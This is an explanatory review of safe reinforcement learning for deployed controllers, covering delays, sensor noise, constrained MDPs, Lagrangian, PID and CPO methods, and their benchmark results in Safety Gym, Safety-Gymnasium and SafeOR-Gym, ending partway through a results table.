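# Safety limits, late observations and noisy sensors in deployed reinforcement learning: the methods and how well they work

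## What makes real equipment harder for reinforcement learning than a simulator?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and comes to favour the actions that scored well. Engineers have tried it on robots, vehicles, data-centre cooling and recommendation systems. Much of the learning happens in simulators, because trial and error involves many mistakes and those made in a simulator don't damage equipment. Real equipment can break, its sensor readings can be late or wrong, and its owners set limits on what it may do. Several families of methods aim to address these problems, and the terms they share are easiest to learn from a small example.

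### A cart, a pole and a Markov decision process

Cart-pole swing-up is a standard control exercise. A pole hangs from a hinge on a cart that slides along a track. The controller must swing the pole upright and keep it there, using only left and right pushes on the cart. In one common simulated version, at every time step the controller receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and returns one number for the push.

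The program that picks the pushes is the *agent*. The situation at time step t is the *state* sₜ, the push is the *action* aₜ, and the score for the step is the *reward* rₜ, which is high when the pole stands upright. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action; nowadays it is usually a neural network. One run of the task from start to cut-off is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

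return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

The formal model behind reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the discount γ, and a transition rule p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that gives the probability of each possible next state. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds no information about what happens next. For the cart-pole, positions and speeds together satisfy this assumption, but positions alone do not, because a pole swinging through the vertical has the same position as one standing still there. Most RL algorithms rely on the Markov assumption because it allows a policy to consult only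 the current state and still be optimal.

A simulator can fit the model exactly. It outputs the true state the instant it computes it, and if the cart hits the end of the track, the next episode starts with an undamaged cart. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), written at Google and DeepMind, describes simulation as having practically unlimited data, clean dynamics and no consequences for bad actions. The real systems it considers, from thermostats to self-driving cars, are slow or expensive to run, change over time and have strong safety constraints.

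### Limits, partial information and delay

An MDP has no natural place for a limit. An engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the cart gets too near the end of the track, but the agent may then find it worthwhile to pay the penalty. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two things apart. Next to the reward it has one or more costs, each with a budget:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k

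Here R(π) is the expected return of the policy, Cₖ(π) its expected total cost of kind k, and Vₖ the limit on that cost. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines three constraints for the cart-pole. The cart must stay between two points on the track, its acceleration must stay under a maximum, and the pole must not turn too fast while it is close to upright. Each constraint is either met or violated at a given step, so the obvious cost is 1 for each step that violates it.

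An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average cost per episode, such as the number of steps that violate a safety limit, while a *hard constraint* allows no violation at any step of any episode. Suppose the budget is an average of 10 violating steps per episode. A policy that breaks the limit for 100 steps in one episode out of ten, and never in the other nine, meets that budget exactly. A proof that a policy meets the budget on average therefore doesn't guarantee that every episode stays within it. Which constraint an engineer needs depends on the harm a violation does. An average suits damage that accumulates well enough, such as heat slowly ageing a motor, but it is poorly suited to cases where a single collision is the harm.

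Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed in 2019 that operators often take their safety limits for granted and never specify them, and that violations are likely to be very rare in a system's logs. A learner trained only on the logs therefore has little evidence of where the limits are.

Unreliable sensors call for another extension, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It separates what the agent observes, x, from the true state, s, and adds an observation function O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the state is s. In the simplest case, a noisy angle sensor reports x = s + ε, where the error ε varies randomly around zero. Sensors don't measure some parts of the state, such as motor wear, build-up in a pipe, or the failure of the sensor itself. Two different states can then produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the current observation must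 treat them alike. The usual solution is to use past observations. Either the agent receives several at once, or its policy is a *recurrent network*, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next.

Delay comes in several kinds, and Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, a survey of the field, gives compact definitions of the main ones. Under an *observation delay* of n steps the agent receives an old state:

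oₜ = sₜ₋ₙ

With an *action delay*, the machine responds to the command sent n steps earlier, so the next state follows p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ). With a *reward delay*, the reward for a step arrives n steps later.

If an observation is three steps old and shows the pole leaning left, whether the pole still leans left depends on the three pushes the agent has sent since. The same observation can therefore call for different actions depending on those pushes, so it is no longer a Markov state. For this reason, Alves Neto treats delay as a structured form of partial observability. He also notes that even a small delay can destabilise a system that was stable without it, which control engineers have long known. In the cart-pole, the correction for a leftward lean can arrive when the pole is already moving right and drive it further right.

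Observation and action delays add up. If each is three steps, six steps pass before a response to an event takes effect. Reward delay affects only learning, because a policy that has finished training does not need rewards to act.

### The nine challenges

The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues set out nine obstacles between RL research and working products:

1. learning from fixed logs that some earlier controller produced;
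2. learning on the real system from few samples;
3. states and actions with many continuous dimensions;
4. safety constraints that the system should never, or hardly ever, violate;
5. tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state, or in which the system drifts or behaves randomly;
6. reward functions that nobody has fully specified, that mix several goals, or that must take account of risk;
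7. operators who want to understand the policy and its actions;
8. computing each action in time for the control loop;
9. large or unknown delays in actuators, sensors or rewards.

Limits, unreliable observations and delays (numbers 4, 5 and 9) belong together because they concern the physical link between controller and machine and last as long as the machine runs. A team can gather more logs or rewrite a reward function before launch, but the finished policy will still be acting on late and imperfect readings near limits it must not cross. These problems also make each other worse, because an agent can keep clear of a limit only if it knows how close it is, and a noisy or outdated reading makes that distance uncertain. Slow computation partly belongs in this group too, since an action that takes too long to compute reaches the machine late. The other obstacles are serious, but they mostly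 concern where the data come from, what the reward should be and how people come to trust the result.

Robotics has largely moved away from one premise of the 2019 list, that good simulators rarely exist and so learning has to take place on the real system and be safe from the first trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, reports far fewer cases of learning on the physical robot than of training in simulation and transferring the policy with no further learning. Training in simulation removes most of the danger of early mistakes, but it introduces the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the simulator used for training and the equipment the policy later controls. For example, if the simulator leaves out a delay, the policy first encounters that delay on the real machine.

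### The 2020 measurements

The 2019 list of nine challenges included definitions and suggested metrics. A year later, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues quantified the effects of eight of them, all but explainability, and released their software as the Real-World RL Suite. It builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, by adding a layer between the agent and the task. This layer can delay observations, actions or rewards, add noise, freeze or blank out sensors, and change the physics from one episode to the next. The strength of each disturbance can be set separately, from having no effect to making the task impossible.

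The experiments used four tasks. Cart-pole swing-up has 5 observed numbers and 1 action. The other three are walking tasks: a two-legged walker with 18 observed numbers and 6 actions, a four-legged robot ("quadruped") with 78 and 12, and a humanoid with 67 and 21. The total reward per episode in the Control Suite cannot exceed 1000 (*Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, 2026), so a score of 900 is close to perfect and a score of 1 means the policy has learned nothing.

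The two learners were among the strongest on these tasks at the time. D4PG (Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains a critic network, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and an actor network, which is the policy. Each update shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. DMPO (Distributional Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) reweights sampled actions and then fits the policy to the reweighted sample by ordinary supervised learning. D4PG's policy outputs a single action for each observation, while DMPO's outputs a probability distribution over actions. Both learners are "distributional" because they predict the full distribution of possible returns, not only the average.

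Each learner trained for 30,000 episodes on each task with five random seeds, and scores are averaged over the last 100 episodes. With all disturbances turned off, D4PG scored 860 on cart-pole, 983 on walker, 999 on quadruped and 934 on humanoid. DMPO's scores were close to these except on humanoid, where it scored 788.

The disturbances were present during training, so the scores measure how well a learner copes when it can practise under delay and noise for 30,000 episodes. They don't measure how well a policy trained in a clean simulator copes when delay is first introduced. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran one experiment of this second kind, but they altered the physics rather than adding delay. They took trained D4PG policies, changed properties such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground, and found that in many cases the policy failed completely.

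### Each disturbance by itself

In tests with delays of 0 to 20 steps, both learners' scores fell as the delay grew, and it made little difference whether the actions or the observations were late. This is roughly what the definitions suggest, since an n-step delay in either one means that the response to an event comes n steps after it.

Late rewards did much less damage. Scores dropped significantly only when the delay reached 100 steps, except on the humanoid, where performance degraded quickly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that a learner can still trace a late reward back to the action that earned it if the connection is fairly plain, which it is not when 21 joints are moving at once. Because reward delay also stops mattering after training, it is the least pressing of the timing problems for equipment, though perhaps not for recommendation systems, where the true reward can be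 weeks away.

To test the effect of noise, they added Gaussian (bell-curve) errors to the actions or the observations, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.3. D4PG tolerated noisy actions fairly well on every task except the humanoid, but noisy observations clearly hurt its performance at the harder settings. The suite applies the same standard deviation to every reading regardless of units, so an error of 0.1 can be serious for one quantity and trivial for another. This limits how far the results apply to any particular sensor.

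A companion experiment added up to 100 channels of pure random noise to the observations. Both learners still reached their best performance on cart-pole, walker and quadruped, though sometimes a little later. A network can learn to ignore useless channels, but noise in a reading it needs, such as the pole's angle, is harmful because it cannot ignore that reading.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two kinds of sensor failure. A *stuck* sensor repeats its last value for some number of steps, and a *dropped* sensor reports zero. They varied the probability of failure from 0 to 70% and its length from 0 to 50 steps, and both kinds degraded performance significantly. At low levels of failure, stuck sensors did less harm, even though, as the researchers note, both kinds lose the same information. A likely reason is that a value frozen for a step or two is still nearly right, whereas zero is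 a believable reading that may be far from the truth. A policy without memory cannot tell a dropped angle sensor from a pole that really is at angle zero.

The number of sensors and joints was a poor guide to difficulty. When each action had to last for several steps, as happens when a controller cannot keep up with its machine, the quadruped's performance fell less than the cart-pole's or the walker's, even though it has far more joints. A four-legged body stays standing when the controller does nothing useful for a moment, so it can cope with late and coarse control that a humanoid cannot. Natural stability is probably a better guide to how much delay a machine can tolerate.

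### All of them at once

The more striking result came from combining the disturbances. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues defined three levels:

| Disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay and observation delay (steps, each) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps per action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on actions and on observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
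| Stuck sensors and dropped sensors (probability, duration) | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Range of pole length in the cart-pole (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Irrelevant extra readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The other three tasks had their own varying property in place of pole length, such as the length of a thigh or a shin. The easy column deserves its name if one takes the rows separately: at those settings each disturbance by itself left the learners close to their best scores. Together they did this:

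| Learner and setting | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, undisturbed | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| DMPO, undisturbed | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| DMPO, medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

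At the easy level, D4PG lost 44% of its score on cart-pole and 89% on humanoid. The quadruped again lost the least, at 21%. Results also became erratic. The standard deviation of the score rose from about 6 points to 85 for D4PG on cart-pole, and from 4 to 211 for DMPO on the quadruped. With five seeds and a spread this large, small differences in the lower rows, such as 281 against 268, are not meaningful.

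The humanoid's performance may collapse partly because it has more readings that can fail. At the suite's easy level, each reading independently has a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping to zero. At least one of the humanoid's 67 readings is therefore false in roughly three steps out of four, compared with one step in ten for the cart-pole's five readings, so the easy level is not equally difficult for all four bodies. At the hard level, by a similar calculation, each sensor is stuck about half of the time or more, and independently at zero about as often. Nobody has worked out the best score any controller could achieve under those conditions, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

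Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the disturbances singly and then all together, but not in pairs, so their experiments don't show which combination did the harm. Delay combined with noise is an obvious possibility, though the published scores can't confirm it. Each weakens the standard remedy for the other. A noisy reading is usually averaged with earlier ones, which are even older when observations arrive late. Delay is usually handled by predicting the present from the last observation, and any error in that observation grows the further ahead the prediction reaches.

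### How much weight the scores bear

These figures are six years old and do not test the best available defences, because the learners had no special provision for delay or sensor failure. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the baseline a "naive learner" and offer it as a starting point for others to beat. Its settings were tuned on the undisturbed tasks, and its policies used only the current observation, which makes them unsuited to a POMDP as defined above.

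Other algorithms soon did better at the easy level. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) introduced STACX, which adjusts its own settings as it trains. It scored 734 on cart-pole and 866 on quadruped, but did no better than D4PG on walker and made essentially no progress on humanoid. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) reported a larger improvement with Sampled MuZero, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to search ahead before acting. The version used for this benchmark also had a recurrent memory. It scored 861 on cart-pole, 960 on walker and 987 on quadruped at the easy level, about what D4PG scored with no disturbance. The comparison is loose because Sampled MuZero was run with three seeds and a different training set-up. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the easy level can be learned, but is too hard for learners without memory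 or planning.

The humanoid is the exception, with a score of 289 on the easy level. Sampled MuZero also scored poorly on the hard level, with 245 on cart-pole, 71 on walker, 348 on quadruped and 1 on humanoid.

The suite's delays are also a fixed number of steps, whereas Alves Neto stresses that latency in real networks fluctuates and that packets go missing. In 2026 he still counts standardised benchmarks for delay among the open problems. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a competing collection of test problems, criticises such suites more broadly for imitating some difficulties of real tasks in virtual environments instead of taking on real problems directly. That seems fair, because only trials on working machines, such as cooling plants, can settle whether the imitated faults resemble the actual ones. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in simulation, of 17 methods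 built for robustness under 273 kinds of disturbance.

The combined benchmark left out the safety constraints, which is its most important omission for anyone who runs equipment. A score of 482 on the cart-pole measures how long the pole stayed up under delay and noise, but not whether the cart stayed within its bounds on the track.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did study constraints, but apart from the delays and the noise. In one experiment the learners ignored the constraints altogether while the suite counted violations. The violations did not fall evenly over an episode: on the cart-pole they bunched in the phase when the cart swings back and forth to get the pole up. In another they folded the constraints into the reward with a fixed weight α between 0 and 1:

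reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints satisfied

Violations fell quickly as α rose, but raising it too far ruined the task, since an agent that earns most of its reward by staying within limits has little reason to swing up a pole. Some values in between gave tolerable compromises. The formula doesn't specify how many violations are allowed, so the only way to find an α that yields an acceptable number is to train a policy, count its violations, and try again.

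## Does constrained policy optimisation keep a policy within its limits?

In constrained policy optimisation, the engineer sets a limit on violations and the training algorithm works out the penalty, so the engineer does not have to search for a workable weight α. *Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty gradually during training, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a specific algorithm despite its general name, recalculates it at every update. Both usually reduce violations in simulation, but the trained policies still exceed their limits quite often.

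### The Lagrangian method

Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy, J_C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the budget (R, C and V in the CMDP formula above). The method merges them into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable price on cost. At λ = 2, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. Training then repeats four steps:

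1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to estimate J_C.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary RL algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost as the score.
4. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. It never goes below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for violations. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. A policy that averages a cost of 60 per episode raises λ by 0.35 in every round, so after ten such rounds each unit of cost cancels 3.5 units of reward.

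Almost any RL algorithm can carry out step 3, which explains much of the method's popularity. The usual choices are TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which keep each new policy close to the last one. Their constrained versions are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

Under certain assumptions, the Lagrangian method converges to the best policy that stays within the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the convergence proofs require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

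### Why the price overshoots, and how PID control damps it

In the example above, the rising Lagrange multiplier eventually brings the policy's cost down from 60 towards 25. When the cost reaches 25, the difference J_C − d is zero and the multiplier stops rising, so it is at its peak. This high multiplier keeps pushing the cost down, perhaps to 5, and the policy loses much of its task performance. The multiplier falls while the cost is below 25, by 0.2 a round when the cost is 5. By the time the cost has climbed back to 25, the multiplier is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots the budget again.

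Stooke and colleagues explain this with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, and control engineers know a controller that acts on such a sum as an *integral* controller, which tends to swing when badly tuned. The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. If x stands for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the excess cost and α for the speed at which the multiplier moves, the combined motion of policy and price in continuous time follows

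ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g = 0

where the matrix A acts as friction and the last term as the pull of the spring. With enough friction the system settles on the budget, but it can swing back and forth on the way. In one of their runs, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, cost and price oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool of industrial control. It adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one. With e = J_C − d as the present excess, the price becomes

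λ = max(0, K_I × (sum of all past e) + K_P × e + K_D × (recent change in e))

The proportional term responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit. With K_P = 0.05 and a limit of 25, a cost of 60 immediately adds 1.75 to the Lagrange multiplier, and this addition is gone once the cost returns to 25. In the spring equation, this term can only add damping. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may itself cause instability.

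On the four-legged robot, the change damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations. Later tests gave mixed results on how much it helps elsewhere. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that a PID version of PPO spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, at similar reward. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian training, even after much tuning. Both results are plausible, because PID control addresses swings in the average cost from one update to the next. It helps little where those swings are small or where the problem is a few bad episodes.

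### How CPO derives its update

A Lagrangian method must run a policy to detect that it exceeds its cost limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted to keep every policy near its limit throughout training. This requires predicting a new policy's cost before running it, using only data from the current policy.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π, compared with following π from the start. For a new policy π′, an exact identity holds:

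J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × average of A_C(s, a), with states and actions both drawn from π′

The learner has no states from π′, because it has not run π′ yet. CPO therefore uses the states that π visited and reweights the actions to match π′. The result is a *surrogate*, an estimate that is accurate when the two policies are close. Achiam and colleagues proved how far off it can be:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × average of A_C over π's states + 2γε/(1−γ)² × D

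D is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and ε is the largest average cost advantage that π′ has in any state. The last term covers the error from assuming that π′ visits the same states as π. It contains (1−γ)² because a changed action alters all later states, each of which can add further costs. A matching lower bound holds for the reward.

Putting the whole right-hand side under the budget would guarantee safety at every update. However, with γ close to 1 the last term is so large that only tiny updates would pass. CPO drops the term and limits the size of the update instead:

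maximise the average reward advantage of π′ over π's states
subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × average of A_C ≤ d
and average KL(π′, π) ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The last line is the trust region, and δ is its size.

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters, with gradients g and b, and the KL divergence as a quadratic with matrix H. This leaves a small problem with one unknown Lagrange multiplier per constraint, which can be solved with a formula when there is only one constraint. CPO solves for the multipliers from scratch at each update, so they don't accumulate past constraint violations. It then shrinks the step until it meets the constraints as estimated from the sampled data.

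Sometimes no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost under the budget. The largest reduction available in one step is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), so the problem has no solution when the current excess is greater than that. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which uses the whole trust region to reduce cost and ignores reward:

θ′ = θ − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. If the cost is 60, the budget is 25 and one step can remove at most 8, CPO needs four recovery steps to reach 28. A single step can then meet the budget, so CPO returns to the ordinary update.

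### The guarantee in numbers

Because the trust region bounds the KL divergence by δ, it also bounds D, by √(δ/2). Substituting this into the inequality gives the guarantee for a single CPO update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1−γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case excess is √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, even for a policy that violates the limit at every step. At these settings, the guarantee therefore allows more cost than any policy could incur.

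The choice of ε = 0.1 is also fair to CPO, since an advantage can in principle be as large as 100 here, and ε is the largest average advantage in any state, including rare ones. At the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller, to bring the worst-case excess down to 5. In practice ε tends to shrink as the two policies move closer together, so this calculation somewhat overstates the problem, but the bound is still far too loose to certify a controller.

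CPO's guarantee also applies only to exact solutions of the update problem, whereas the working algorithm uses approximations and sampled data. Achiam and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended a safety margin. They added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, and had CPO keep the total below the limit.

CPO can work well despite its loose bound, because the surrogate can be accurate on ordinary tasks even if nobody can prove it for the worst one. In the original tests, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, with 5 training seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others. CPO held the cost close to its limit in every test, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. The comparison method,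 a Lagrangian method with the same trust region, usually met the limit by the end of training, but its cost spiked along the way. In the ant's circle task, the spike came around update 350, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust.

The same paper shows why a fixed penalty is hard to set. On the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced policies that violated the cost limit by a very large margin, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

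### What a budget on the average permits

The rarer the episodes that exceed an average budget, the further each one can exceed it. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, each violating step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25. A policy that violates the limit at every step of one episode in 40, and never in the other 39, has an average cost of 1,000/40 = 25, so it meets the budget. A policy that violates the limit for exactly 25 steps in every episode also meets it. Under the CMDP, the two policies are equally safe.

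The first of these policies is also easy to miss in testing. If bad episodes occur independently, a ten-episode test has a 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, chance of containing none of them. With 100 episodes, the chance is still about 8%. The same problem affects training, because the penalty weight falls after batches without a bad episode and rises sharply after the occasional batch with one.

Measured costs have long tails. *Saute RL* reports the spread across episodes on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. Under CPO the mean cost was 16.75, but the worst tenth of episodes cost at least 53 and the worst hundredth at least 73. PID-Lagrangian training had a lower mean of 13.72 but a longer tail, with a 99th percentile of 83. An unconstrained learner had a mean of 19.88 and 90th and 99th percentiles of 52 and 68, so constrained training lowered the mean on this task but did not shorten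 the tail. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can respond to how much is left. With this method the mean cost was 0.22 and both percentiles were zero, for a slightly lower task score (2.81 against 2.91 for CPO). These results cover one task and come from the paper that proposes the method, but they suggest that the task can be done without the long tail.

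One alternative is to constrain a different statistic, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. This exposes the policy that fails in one episode of 40, because its average cost over the worst 2.5% of episodes is 1,000. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that an episode leaves the safe set at any point. Requiring 99% of episodes to be safe rejects the same policy, which achieves only 97.5%, and also rejects one that spends 25 steps outside the safe set in every episode.

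The share of episodes with any violation can't exceed the average number of violating steps per episode, so a small enough budget for that average also limits the probability of a violation. For example, a budget of 0.01 ensures that at least 99% of episodes have no violations. But this is stricter than necessary, because an episode with 100 violating steps counts a hundred times as much towards the average as an episode with one. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. However, the gradient of that probability has no simple expression, and much of their work is on estimating it.

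Developers of language models have also used the Lagrangian method. For Safe RLHF (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful a model's answers were. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second, then used a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two during fine-tuning. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) cites the work as a case where constraints are a more natural way to specify a task, and Ji and colleagues cite it among studies in which constrained RL made models less toxic. The limit applies to the average cost across many prompts and answers, so a model can stay within it and still give a dangerous answer to a rare prompt.

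### Safety Gym: CPO loses to the simpler method

The ranking from the original CPO tests reversed in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a public set of simulated tasks. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three jobs (reach a goal, press a button or push a box) and two hazard levels (few or many). The layout changes in every episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route, and each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 towards the safety limit.

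Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five algorithms on all 18 tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure:

| Algorithm | Return at the end | Excess over the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
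| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed 97–98% of the excess and CPO only about 41%. CPO kept far more of the return, but Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that keeps it. They describe the result as surprising, and bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation because one of them, Achiam, was first author of the CPO paper. Ji and colleagues point to CPO's approximations, which can occasionally produce a bad update. Those approximations are probably worse in the cluttered, constantly changing layouts than they were on an open circle, though the scores alone don't establish the cause.

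The table also shows that the Lagrangian policies earned a quarter to a third of the unconstrained agents' return. Some loss is unavoidable because the unconstrained agents drive straight through hazards. The benchmark doesn't include the best return a safe policy could achieve, so we can't tell how much of the loss was necessary.

### Violations during training and after it

In the table, the excess at the end measures only the finished policy. The *cost rate* in the last column is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so it includes the early period before the agent has learned anything. PPO-Lagrangian finished close to its limit, but over the whole run it accumulated about a quarter of the unconstrained learner's cost.

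Those early costs do real harm only when the policy learns on a physical robot. Most robotics teams train in simulation, so the finished policy's costs usually matter more. CPO is mainly meant to keep the policy near its cost limit at each update, which is most useful in the less common case of training on the robot itself.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely during training can have the same cost rate as a steady one. A team that stops training at a fixed time may also end up with a policy whose cost is at a peak. Ji and colleagues sorted policies during training by how far their cost was from the limit. PPO-Lagrangian fell into the extreme categories, far over the limit or far too cautious, more often than CPO. Measuring several saved policies and keeping a good one is a simple precaution, provided that the test includes enough episodes to reveal rare failures.

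### Safety-Gymnasium: more algorithms, similar trouble

Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended the benchmark, and published a library of 16 algorithms with it. Several were designed to keep CPO's idea without its awkward mathematics. PCPO first takes a step that improves reward, then *projects* the result onto the nearest policy that meets the constraint. FOCOPS solves the constrained problem for an idealised policy that isn't tied to a network, then fits the network to the solution. CUP also avoids CPO's heaviest approximations. FOCOPS and CUP are *first-order* methods, which need only gradients and not the matrix H.

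Each finished policy had an average cost limit of 25 per episode. The 20 navigation tasks resemble those of Safety Gym, and the six velocity tasks ask a simulated body to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Counting the published averages at or under the limit gives this:

| Algorithm | Type | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Velocity tasks within limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
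| TRPO-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| RCPO | Lagrangian | 7 | 6 |
| CPPO-PID | Lagrangian with PID | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | Trust region | 8 | 6 |
| PCPO | Projection | 9 | 6 |
| CUP | First-order | 11 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | First-order | 7 | 5 |

On the velocity tasks, the methods met the limit in 44 of 48 cases. PPO-Lagrangian cut costs there by 98% but also reduced reward by 45%. On the navigation tasks, the eight algorithms met the limit in only 73 of 160 cases, and in 32 of the 87 failures the average cost was more than twice the limit. Chance affects navigation far more, because the hazards move between episodes while the speed limit is fixed. The counts are approximate, since an average near the limit could easily fall on the other side in a repeat.

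PPO-Lagrangian's lead is partly misleading because in 7 of its 14 successes it earned less than 15% of the unconstrained reward. In one of those, its reward was negative. A robot that stays near its starting point hits few hazards. On the task where the car presses buttons, for example, PPO-Lagrangian used about half of its cost budget and earned 1% of the unconstrained reward.

An algorithm's implementation can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with older ones. On the car's button task, FOCOPS reached 1.21 times the cost limit in their library and 6.02 times in the original code, which also earned much more reward. On the humanoid speed task, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 2.38 times the limit in their library, but only 0.01 and 0.79 times in two others. These differences are larger than most of the improvements reported in papers on new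 algorithms, so a claim to beat CPO or PPO-Lagrangian depends heavily on which implementation was used for comparison.

### SafeOR-Gym: comparison with a known optimum

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, supply the missing yardstick of the best return possible within the limits. Their nine problems come from industrial planning, including scheduling power generators, running a supply chain and blending chemical products. In the deterministic test cases a conventional optimisation program can find the best solution that breaks no constraint, so the gap to a perfect safe policy is measurable. They trained five constrained algorithms and tested the finished policies over 10 episodes. The table gives the results for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on seven problems, with costs in each problem's own units:

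| Problem | Optimal safe reward | CPO: reward (cost) | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid expansion | −268 | −313 (0) | −352 (0) |
| Supply-chain inventory | 11,266 | 7,303 (0) | 7,198 (0) |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,284 (29.6) | −1,273 (19.9) |
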